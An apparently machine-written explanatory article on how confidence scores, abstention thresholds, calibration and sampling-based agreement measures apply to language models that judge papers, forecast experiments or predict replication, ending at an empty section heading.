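# Confidence thresholds for language-model reviewers of scientific work

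## What a confidence threshold does

A language-model reviewer is a language model that gives a verdict or a forecast about scientific work, such as a submitted paper, a published finding or an experiment that nobody has run yet. Many of these systems attach a confidence score to each verdict, and the score should be higher when the verdict is more likely to be right. Whoever runs the system can then choose a threshold and use only the verdicts whose scores reach it. The system abstains on all other cases, and a person or another model may take them over.

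People build language-model reviewers mostly because there is too much to read. AI agents can generate hundreds of research ideas for a single goal, far more than anyone can test, and conference submissions keep rising. But the human judgements that these reviewers try to match are inconsistent. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees judged the same papers. Roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. A system that tries to predict such decisions will often be wrong, so it is important to know which of its verdicts to trust.

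### Four kinds of verdict

In Konan and colleagues' own task, their models predict from a paper alone whether a conference accepted or rejected it. A prediction is correct if it matches the conference's decision, which is not the same as the paper's merit.

Another task is to compare two ideas before anyone has tried them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) examined whether models could predict which of a pair of methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot past its safety rules, would score better on a set of standard tests. Off-the-shelf models of that time did no better than guessing. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards. A small model they trained on these pairs picked the better method 77.1% of the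 time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5, which had no such training.

A reviewer can also forecast how an experiment will turn out. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 such questions, based on physics, chemistry and biology studies published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the result as a multiple-choice answer, a free-form answer or a number.

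The last task is to forecast whether a published finding will replicate. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, use "replicability" to mean that similar methods give consistent results on new data. (Reproducibility is a weaker test, which reruns the same code on the same data.) Replication studies are slow and expensive, and forecasts help researchers decide which findings to check first. Chakravorti and colleagues make their forecasts with a market where software agents and people trade contracts on the outcome, and they treat the price as the probability. A language model can also supply such a probability.

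In all four tasks the outcome eventually becomes known, so each verdict can be marked right or wrong. But accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, because guessing does better on some than on others. Random guessing gets half of the idea pairs right. At a conference that accepts 30% of its submissions, a system that always answers "reject" is right 70% of the time. On a question that asks for a number, a blind guess is almost never right.

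### One paper through the system

PaperScorer makes a convenient case to follow from start to finish. Konan and colleagues first strip the paper of author names, affiliations, acknowledgements and references, then give the model either the text or pictures of the pages. The model has to answer with a single word, Accept or Reject. Before it produces that word it assigns a probability to every word it could produce, and the researchers read off the two that matter:

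$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{P(\text{Accept})}{P(\text{Accept}) + P(\text{Reject})}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of .24 to Accept and .72 to Reject, with the remaining .04 spread over other words. The acceptance probability is then .24/(.24 + .72), or .25. The verdict is Reject, and the confidence score is the probability of that verdict, .75. The system releases the verdict if the threshold is .70 and abstains if it is .80. In practice, Konan and colleagues also rescale the probabilities because the raw ones are somewhat too high.

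The score measures confidence in the verdict, whether the verdict is to accept or reject. If the model gives a paper a .05 probability of acceptance, the verdict is to reject and the confidence score is .95.

A system that abstains can still keep its answer. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, and keep the withheld answers as weaker candidates that an expert can look at separately. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, lists other options for a withheld case: sending it to a more powerful model or collecting more data.

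### The reject option

Confidence thresholds apply to other systems besides language models, and the idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived an optimum rule for when a recognition system should decline to answer, and a general relation between its error rate and how often it declines. Under the rule, the system declines when the probability of its most likely answer is below a cut-off, which depends on how bad an error is relative to an abstention.

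Engineers came to call abstention the "reject option". The name is confusing here because Reject is also a verdict on a paper, whereas a reviewer that abstains gives no verdict.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to decline a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the evidence itself points both ways, as with a borderline paper that splits its reviewers. Novel cases lie where the system had little or no training data, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). A paper from an unfamiliar field would be an example. More training on similar papers may help with the unfamiliar paper but will do much less for the borderline one.

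Much of today's vocabulary comes from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). They adopted the term "selective classification" for a predictor paired with a rule that decides when to use it. They described this pair by its coverage and its risk, which is the average loss on the cases it answers. If every error counts the same, risk is one minus accuracy.

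El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a learner that can decline to answer could be guaranteed never to be wrong when it does answer. It can, under the strong assumption that at least one of the rules it considers fits every case without exception. The learner keeps all the rules that agree with its training data and answers only when they all give the same answer. If the list of candidate rules is finite, the share of cases it has to decline shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the list is infinite, the guarantee can become worthless because the learner may have to decline everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a situation where this happens even with simple linear rules.

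The assumption does not hold for acceptance decisions. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on some of the papers they both reviewed, so no rule based only on the paper could have matched both committees. A threshold may reduce errors on these decisions, but it cannot guarantee that there will be none.

### Coverage, accuracy, calibration, discrimination

Take a system that has judged a set of cases whose outcomes have since become known. Write $s$ for a verdict's confidence score and $\tau$ for the threshold. Coverage is the share of all cases on which the system gives a verdict:

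$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of verdicts with } s \ge \tau}{\text{number of cases}}$$

Selective accuracy is the share of right verdicts among those it gives:

$$\text{selective accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of right verdicts with } s \ge \tau}{\text{number of verdicts with } s \ge \tau}$$

Moving the threshold from low to high and plotting one against the other gives the coverage–accuracy curve.

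Calibration and discrimination describe the score itself and need no threshold. A score is perfectly calibrated if, in the definition that Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use,

$$\Pr(\text{verdict is right} \mid s = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Of the verdicts that come with a score of .80, then, 80% are right.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. One common measure is the chance that a right verdict, picked at random, has a higher score than a wrong verdict picked at random:

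$$\Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}})$$

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is .5 when the score carries no information about which verdicts are right, and 1 when it ranks every right verdict above every wrong one. A published AUC may measure a related but different quantity. The main one that Konan and colleagues report, for example, is the chance that an accepted paper gets a higher acceptance score than a rejected one.

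### Ten papers

The table below lists ten papers judged by an invented reviewer, with the highest score first. The last two columns give the coverage and selective accuracy when the threshold equals that row's score.

| Score | Verdict | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | right | 10% | 100% |
| .92 | right | 20% | 100% |
| .88 | right | 30% | 100% |
| .81 | wrong | 40% | 75% |
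| .77 | right | 50% | 80% |
| .70 | right | 60% | 83% |
| .64 | wrong | 70% | 71% |
| .60 | right | 80% | 75% |
| .55 | wrong | 90% | 67% |
| .52 | wrong | 100% | 60% |

Releasing everything gives 60% accuracy. A threshold of .75 releases the top five, of which four are right, so accuracy rises to 80% at half the coverage. A threshold of .85 releases three papers, with all three right.

That 100% is weak evidence. There are 120 ways to pick three papers out of these ten, and in 20 of them all three verdicts are right. A score unrelated to correctness would therefore rank three right verdicts highest one time in six. Rabanser and Papernot include a term for this kind of noise in their analysis. This term shrinks only with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

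The same noise makes the curve jagged. Raising the threshold from .75 to .80 *lowers* accuracy from 80% to 75%, because it drops a right verdict at .77 and keeps the wrong one at .81. A threshold of .65 gives higher accuracy (83%) and higher coverage (60%) than .75, but this is not a good reason to choose .65, because the bumps would fall at different thresholds with another ten papers.

With more cases, the pattern can be real. At a threshold of 70%, PaperScorer gave verdicts on about a third of its test papers from the conference ICLR, and nearly 80% of those verdicts were right. When it had to judge all the test papers, its best version was right on 68%.

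### Thresholding corrects no verdict

In the ten-paper example, the reviewer reaches the same answers at every threshold, and four of them are wrong. Raising the threshold withholds some of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones. The reviewer delivers six right answers with no threshold, four at .75 and three at .85. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the withheld papers.

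Since a threshold can only select, there is a ceiling on what it can do. Rabanser and Papernot write it down for a score that ranks every right verdict above every wrong one. If a reviewer has accuracy $a$ at full coverage, its best possible selective accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The invented reviewer gets six of ten verdicts right. If its confidence ranked every right verdict above every wrong one, its accuracy would stay at 100% up to 60% coverage, but its actual accuracy there is 83%. At 80% coverage, the highest possible accuracy is 6/8, or 75%, and the reviewer reaches it because all six right verdicts are among its eight most confident.

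The distance to the ceiling depends on discrimination, and calibration does little to reduce it. The ten scores average .73 while only 60% of the verdicts are right, so this reviewer is overconfident. But it ranks its verdicts fairly well. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, 20 have the higher score on the right one, an AUC of .83. Subtracting .13 from every score lowers the average to about .60, in line with the accuracy, and keeps the order the same. A threshold of .62 on the new scores then releases the same five papers that .75 released before. Rabanser and Papernot make the general point that an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which papers are released at any given coverage. The adjustment is still useful because it helps people judge how likely a verdict with a score of .80 is to be right.

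A score can also be perfectly calibrated and useless for selection. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) gives a simple example. If 30% of studies replicate, a forecaster that assigns each of them a probability of .30 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the studies that will replicate from those that won't. Every study gets the verdict "will not replicate" with a confidence of .70, so a threshold of .70 or lower releases every verdict, and a higher one releases none.

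Real systems show milder versions of this. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before starting a maths problem, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem. A version trained with a different method got 87.8% right.

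*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems whose forecasts matched the spread of human experts' judgements modestly well but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. In the first round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, every team's forecasts beat random numbers but lost to a single constant value. The contest's error measure penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking, so a team could lose to the constant, which cannot rank claims at all, and still rank them well enough for a threshold to be useful.

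In SciPredict, models and human experts had about the same overall accuracy, near 20%. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated, so a threshold on that confidence would have reduced the number of answers without making them more accurate. (Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.) The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. A threshold on the experts' ratings would select answers that are mostly right, but not many of them. Because only 20% of the experts' answers were right overall, a group that is 80% right can include at most a quarter of the questions.

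## Confidence from a single answer

The confidence score that takes the least compute comes from the same answer as the verdict. It can be the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the word giving its verdict, or the stated confidence, which is a number the model writes when prompted to rate how likely its verdict is to be correct. The two can differ widely for the same answer.

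### Token probability

PaperScorer's confidence score, from the previous section, is a token probability. Tokens are the words and word fragments a language model builds its text from. Programming interfaces usually return the natural logarithms of token probabilities, so an operator has to convert them. If the interface returns −0.46 for Accept and −2.66 for Reject, the probabilities are .63 and .07. Dividing each by their sum gives a verdict of Accept with a confidence of .90.

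Because of the division, the score doesn't show how much probability the model gave the two words in total. Probabilities of .009 and .001 also give .90, although the model would then write something else 99% of the time. Konan and colleagues checked for this and found that, after training on past decisions, their models put almost all the probability on the two words. The training also made the score informative. Before it, the text model they started from predicted Accept for nearly every paper, and its score ranked accepted papers above rejected ones no better than chance.

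### Hidden probabilities

Some providers don't show token probabilities at all. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that several GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. According to a third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the GPT-5.1 model returned the probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not if the user also required a fixed output format. These are users' reports about models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the rules may have changed.

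Without token probabilities, an operator has to ask the model for a number. Konan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate each paper from 1 to 10. The ratings ranked accepted ICLR papers above rejected ones moderately well, with an AUC of about .69 when the models saw the pages as images. But the ratings are not probabilities of acceptance, so Konan and colleagues reported no calibration for these models. A ten-point rating also allows only a few thresholds.

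### Reasoning before the verdict

Even where the token probability is available, it means something different when the model reasons before giving a verdict. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model states it, so the token probability is high because the verdict matches the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this in models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. On a set of visual maths problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4% but cut the ranking score of its token probability from .43 to .22. A version trained to reason got 80.3% right, but its token probability scored .01. A threshold on token probability would have been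 useless for this version, the most accurate of the three.

To find out why, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions where the model's answer appeared in its reasoning. They blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning, kept the final answer fixed and recomputed its probability. The ranking score rose from .14 to .48, close to the .50 the model had without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to .21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning did not cause the problem.

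Text-only models also settle on an answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer as models reasoned through maths problems and other tasks. The probability tended to stay near its starting level and then jump to its final level, usually within a single sentence. Gemma 4 26B often made this jump after 13–23% of its reasoning. The text after the jump hardly affected the answer, so a long, careful-looking argument there is not a sign that the model reconsidered.

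PaperScorer's reasoning version also did badly. It was 55% accurate on ICLR papers, compared with 68% for the version that answers in one word. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the two versions were also trained differently. Konan and colleagues think a single noisy accept-or-reject signal is not enough to teach a model long reasoning.

One way around the problem is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the token probability of "yes". This method gave mixed results in Welch and colleagues' tests. With reasoning prompts, its ranking score rose from .47 to .56 on the maths problems but fell from .71 to .31 on a task of naming cat and dog breeds. Agreement between repeated answers, which the next section covers, did better on most tasks.

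### Stated confidence

Any model can state its confidence, whatever information its provider hides. But models generate that number as text, and they tend to favour a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

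A threshold accepts or rejects all of Gemini's 100s together, so an operator can't get coverage between 0 and 68%. The scores were still informative, with AUCs from .74 to .88. All the models' scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still gave scores near the top instead of spreading them over the new range.

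The confidence stated by smaller models can be much less reliable. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of the questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same questions. Stated confidence averaged 60–78 percentage points above the models' accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probabilities. On easier tests, stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated. The gap was widest where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread over several answers, which are the cases a threshold is supposed to catch.

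### Open-weight models as reviewers

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested stated confidence on scientific papers. They collected 28,033 papers and 77,845 human reviews from OpenReview, a site that publishes peer reviews. Nine open-weight models (models anyone can download), none specially trained for the task, read the full text of the papers and gave each a rating out of 10 and a confidence score. Five of the models also rated the papers from the title, keywords and abstract alone.

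The models' ratings correlated only weakly with those of the human reviewers, at about .15 at best and close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B working from abstracts. The models were also far too generous, with average ratings on full papers of 7.6 to 9.0, some 3 to 5 points above the human averages. On papers that people had rated 7 or higher, the models were off by a point or less, but this doesn't show that they recognise good papers, because a reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would do equally well.

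The models' stated confidence stayed around 8 to 9 out of 10, however wrong their ratings were. It varied more when they saw only the abstract. With the full text, nearly all the confidence scores fell between 7 and 10, but the ratings hardly improved. The average error of Qwen3-32B fell from 2.7 to 2.5 points, while that of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 2.8 to 3.4. The four models that reason before answering were no better at reporting lower confidence when their ratings were wrong.

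Imitation may explain some of this. Akella and colleagues examined two of the reasoning models more closely and found that the models were almost always highly certain of the next word in a review. The models' reviews were also close in meaning to the human ones. So the models had learned how a review reads, which often includes a high confidence rating. Human reviewers in the dataset tended to report a confidence of 7 to 10 on papers they rated between 3 and 6. Akella and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence rating reflects whatever it came to associate with the word "confidence" in training, but they leave the cause open.

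Some disagreement with human reviewers is unavoidable, because they typically differ from each other by 1 to 1.5 points on the same paper. The prompt also contributed to the generous ratings. With explicit scoring instructions and more reasoning, the average error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points on a subset of 339 papers. The study doesn't report whether the model's confidence also became more informative.

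### Usable information behind the numbers

A model can have information about its own errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models whose stated confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity on the same questions reached AUCs of .6 to .8.

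Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the token probability of the chosen answer and the model's stated confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

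GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. The lower its token probability was in the first round, the more likely it was to abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty or topic. To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, Kumaran and colleagues used another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its internal activity differed between high- and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest.

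So the models do act on a kind of confidence, but not as well as they could. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and when it could abstain, it got 69.1% of the ones it answered right. Yet its token probabilities had an AUC of .90 on a separate set of questions. If they ranked the test questions equally well, a threshold that released the same share of answers, 43%, would have made at least 81% of the released answers correct, even in the worst case that an AUC of .90 allows. An operator who can read the token probabilities may therefore get better results by setting a threshold on them than by letting the model decide when to abstain.

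Writing a confidence threshold into the prompt does not reliably make a model follow it. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given level. When that level was about 46%, GPT-4o abstained half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%, even though the instruction called for an answer.

Token probability was better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only loosely related (correlations of .3 to .4), and each helped predict when a model would abstain. Gemma's internal activity predicted both confidence scores quite well but predicted whether the answer was right only slightly better than chance (AUC of .59), so it did not reveal correct judgements that the scores had missed.

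In all the work above, the models judged answers to multiple-choice questions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve than to those they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family.

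In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models 512 series of nine contracts. Each contract paid a dollar if the model solved the task and cost it a dollar if it failed, and the model could solve about half of the tasks. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept about half, and its profits rose. It had in effect raised its threshold for accepting a contract, though it still overestimated its chances and had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve.

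On 500 longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures at the end of a task than at the start. So when a reviewer reads a paper in many steps, a confidence score given at the end isn't necessarily more informative than one given early on.

An operator can correct for overconfidence by rescaling the scores or choosing a higher threshold. Neither fixes a poor ranking, so some researchers try to train the model to give better scores.

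### Training a better confidence score

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and those that earn a high reward become more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. This reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does not penalize the model for always stating a high number.

A second version subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence. With $s$ for the stated confidence and $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

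$$y - (s - y)^2$$

A right answer given with a confidence of .9 scores .99, and a wrong one with the same confidence scores −.81. If the model states a confidence $s$ and its chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is $p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$. This is smallest when $s = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance. But a score can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, as the constant forecaster in the previous section showed.

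Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward the ranking itself. They pool 1,536 answers to different questions and sort them from least to most confident. An answer's weight grows with its place in the order, and the model earns that weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. With $N$ answers, the weight of the one in place $r$ is

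$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-r+1}$$

For four answers, the weights are .25, .58, 1.08 and 2.08, from least to most confident. A mistake in the most confident answer counts about eight times as much as one in the least confident, because the most confident answer is included at every threshold that releases any answers.

Luo and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with all three rewards on questions that require combining several facts. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

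| Reward | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Selective accuracy at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | .98 | .56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and calibration | .45 | .39 | .05 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | .89 | .52 | .24 | 66.0% |

The calibration reward produced confidence scores that best matched actual accuracy, while the ranking reward produced the most useful scores for setting a threshold. The models were also tested on medical exam questions, which none of them had trained on, to find a threshold that would give 75% accuracy. No threshold did so for the correctness-only model. The calibrated model met the target on the questions used to set the threshold but fell to 72.2% on new ones, while the ranking model reached 78.9% on both. Of 1,273 questions, the threshold kept only about 18 answers (1.4%) from the calibrated model and 38 (3.0%)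 from the ranking model, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

Training doesn't always improve a model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a pre-registered attempt on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The attempt failed, and the training worked only with changes made after the results were known.

### Training a model to abstain

A model can also be trained to abstain. One method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $2p - 1$ for answering, so it should answer when $p$ is above .5. Increasing the reward for abstention to .5 should raise that cut-off to .75.

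In practice, the abstention reward is a poor way to control coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across these rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. Adjusting a threshold outside the model can produce any coverage without retraining.

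Abstention training produced fewer errors at the same coverage than a threshold on the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues counted errors to find out whether the trained models had become better at abstaining or just better at answering. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then abstains on 30 of them. If 24 of those 30 answers would have been wrong, 16 errors remain among 70 answers, so choosing well what to withhold has cut the error rate from 40% to 23%. If training has also turned four of the remaining wrong answers into right ones, 12 errors remain, and better answering has cut the rate further, to 17%.

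On average, the untrained model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. A threshold on a strong outside score, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, did about equally well, at 84.6%. By this comparison, the whole advantage of abstention training came from better answers.

But the result depends on the outside score. A threshold on the average token probability of a single answer reached only 59.5%, about 25 points less than TruthRL. At 70% coverage, a gap of that size corresponds to almost 11 percentage points of error, roughly twice what TruthRL gained from better answers. The training would therefore improve abstention for an operator who has only token probabilities from a single answer, but not for one who can sample repeatedly.

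Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy alone, then used a confidence threshold to decide which answers to keep. Their best version computed the confidence score from the model's internal activity. When it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, which is trained to abstain, its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. That is close to a tie, but it shows that a model trained only for accuracy can match one trained to abstain if a threshold is added. The tests used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions.

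Luo and colleagues' results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues', although they seem to show the opposite. Luo and colleagues' ranking reward left accuracy at full coverage about the same and improved it at low coverage, so the gain must have come from better confidence scores. The correctness-only model they compared against stated almost the same confidence for every answer, which left a lot of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared against a strong outside score, which left hardly any.

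Improving the answers is probably the harder route for language-model reviewers, because acceptance decisions are partly random and training can't teach a model to predict that part. Training for accuracy can also damage the confidence score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it often made Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities worse at separating right from wrong answers, while a classifier refitted to the retrained model's internal activity still worked well. A retrained reviewer's confidence score therefore needs to be tested again, even if its verdicts have improved.

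## Confidence from agreement between runs and models

A model's verdict seems safer if it rejects a paper in ten out of ten runs than in only six. An operator can therefore collect several answers to the same question, from one model or several, and use their agreement as the confidence score. This takes more compute than a score from a single answer, but it works when the provider hides token probabilities, and it doesn't depend on a model's stated confidence.

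### Counting repeated answers

The simplest procedure is to ask one model the same question several times and count the verdicts. If eight of ten runs end in Reject, the verdict is Reject and the confidence score is .80. The runs differ because a language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable word, so ten runs give nearly the same answer and their agreement doesn't measure confidence.

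For a model that answers in one word, counting verdicts across repeated runs is mostly unnecessary. At a temperature of 1, the share of runs that end in Reject is a rough estimate of the token probability of Reject. If that probability is .75, the share in ten runs has a standard error of .14, while a single run gives the exact figure if token probabilities are available.

Counting how often runs agree is more useful when the model reasons first, because the reasoning makes its token probability a poor guide to confidence. Separate runs can reason differently and reach different verdicts, so their agreement also reflects uncertainty in the reasoning. This may be why agreement between repeated answers was the better measure on most of Welch and colleagues' tasks.

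Ten runs with two possible verdicts allow only six agreement scores, from .5 to 1, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from. Short reviews are cheap to repeat. The 23,652 model reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost about $1,380 at list prices, or 5.8 cents each. At that rate, ten reviews would cost around 60 cents per paper.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting breaks down when the answers are sentences. Asked to forecast an experiment, a model might answer "the yield falls by half" in one run and "yield drops about 50%" in the next, and a simple count would treat these as two different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, solves this by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which another language model can check. If $q_k$ is the share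 of answers in group $k$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Ten answers in one group give an entropy of 0, the most confident score possible. Six answers in one group and four in another give .67. Six in one group and four that each stand alone give 1.23. Counting gives a confidence of .60 in both of the last two cases, but entropy gives lower confidence in the second because the remaining answers are scattered. When the answer can only be Accept or Reject, entropy and counting rank the papers the same way, so there is no reason to use entropy, the more complicated measure.

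Results for semantic entropy are mixed. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested it on models that judge pairs of texts. It was mostly no better than token probability or stated confidence, although it took more computation. Zhang and colleagues later found that, on factual questions, a score that compares the meanings of sampled answers was far better than token probability at finding wrong answers.

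In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on short questions. On general knowledge, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs from .75 to .88. But one of the models, Qwen3 4B, had an entropy of zero on a large share of the questions, including many it got wrong, even though its AUC was .84. No entropy threshold can separate those wrong answers from right ones with the same score, and a threshold would withhold them last.

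On biomedical questions, another of the models could reach a 15% error rate with entropy-based scores only by answering almost none of them. Adding a classifier that reads the model's internal activity lowered the error rate among the most confident answers. The classifier could tell some of the zero-entropy answers apart because it was trained on examples marked right or wrong, whereas entropy uses only the model's own answers. Phillips and colleagues leave open whether larger models or longer answers show the same problem.

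### Simulated Annotators

Repeated runs normally use the same prompt, but Jung and colleagues varied it. Their models picked the better of two texts, such as two chatbot answers, and a verdict counted as right if it matched most human annotators' choice. People often disagree about such pairs, so a good confidence score should be lower when annotators are likely to disagree.

Their method, Simulated Annotators, shows the model a few past judgements by one annotator, asks for a verdict on a new pair and records the token probabilities. It repeats this with the past judgements of other annotators and averages the results:

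$$s(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p\big(y \mid x;\ (x_{1,j}, y_{1,j}), \dots, (x_{K,j}, y_{K,j})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the new pair and $y$ is a possible verdict. There are $N$ annotators with $K$ past judgements each, and $y_{i,j}$ is the choice that annotator $j$ made on the pair $x_{i,j}$. Suppose the model is prompted with each of five annotators' judgements in turn and gives probabilities of .90, .80, .95, .30 and .60 that the first text is better. The verdict is then the first text, with a confidence equal to the average, .71. A prompt with only one annotator's judgements could have given a confidence as high as .95.

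The table shows the results for GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge Jung and colleagues tested, on AlpacaEval, a collection of paired chatbot answers. Two rows come from control experiments in which they kept the five prompts but changed the labels on the examples.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | .217 | .64 |
| Stated confidence | .215 | .55 |
| Five prompts, random labels | .113 | .71 |
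| Five prompts, majority labels | .106 | .72 |
| Simulated Annotators | .095 | .72 |

The new method cut the calibration error on this test by more than half, mostly by averaging over several prompts with examples in them. Simulating annotators added little, since examples with randomly assigned labels, which contain no information about anyone's preferences, already lowered the error to .113. Real labels mattered more on a second test, with summaries, where the error was .196 for token probability, .079 with random labels and .039 with the labels of individual annotators.

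The row with majority labels is the practical option for a language-model reviewer. Conference reviewers are usually anonymous, so an outside operator can't collect one reviewer's past judgements, but past decisions are often public. Each prompt could include a different handful of past papers and their decisions. Jung and colleagues also used their score to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, which is covered in the section on setting the threshold.

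All the simulated annotators are still the same model. If it has missed a flaw in a paper's statistics, showing it another person's preferences is unlikely to help.

### Ten reviews of the same paper

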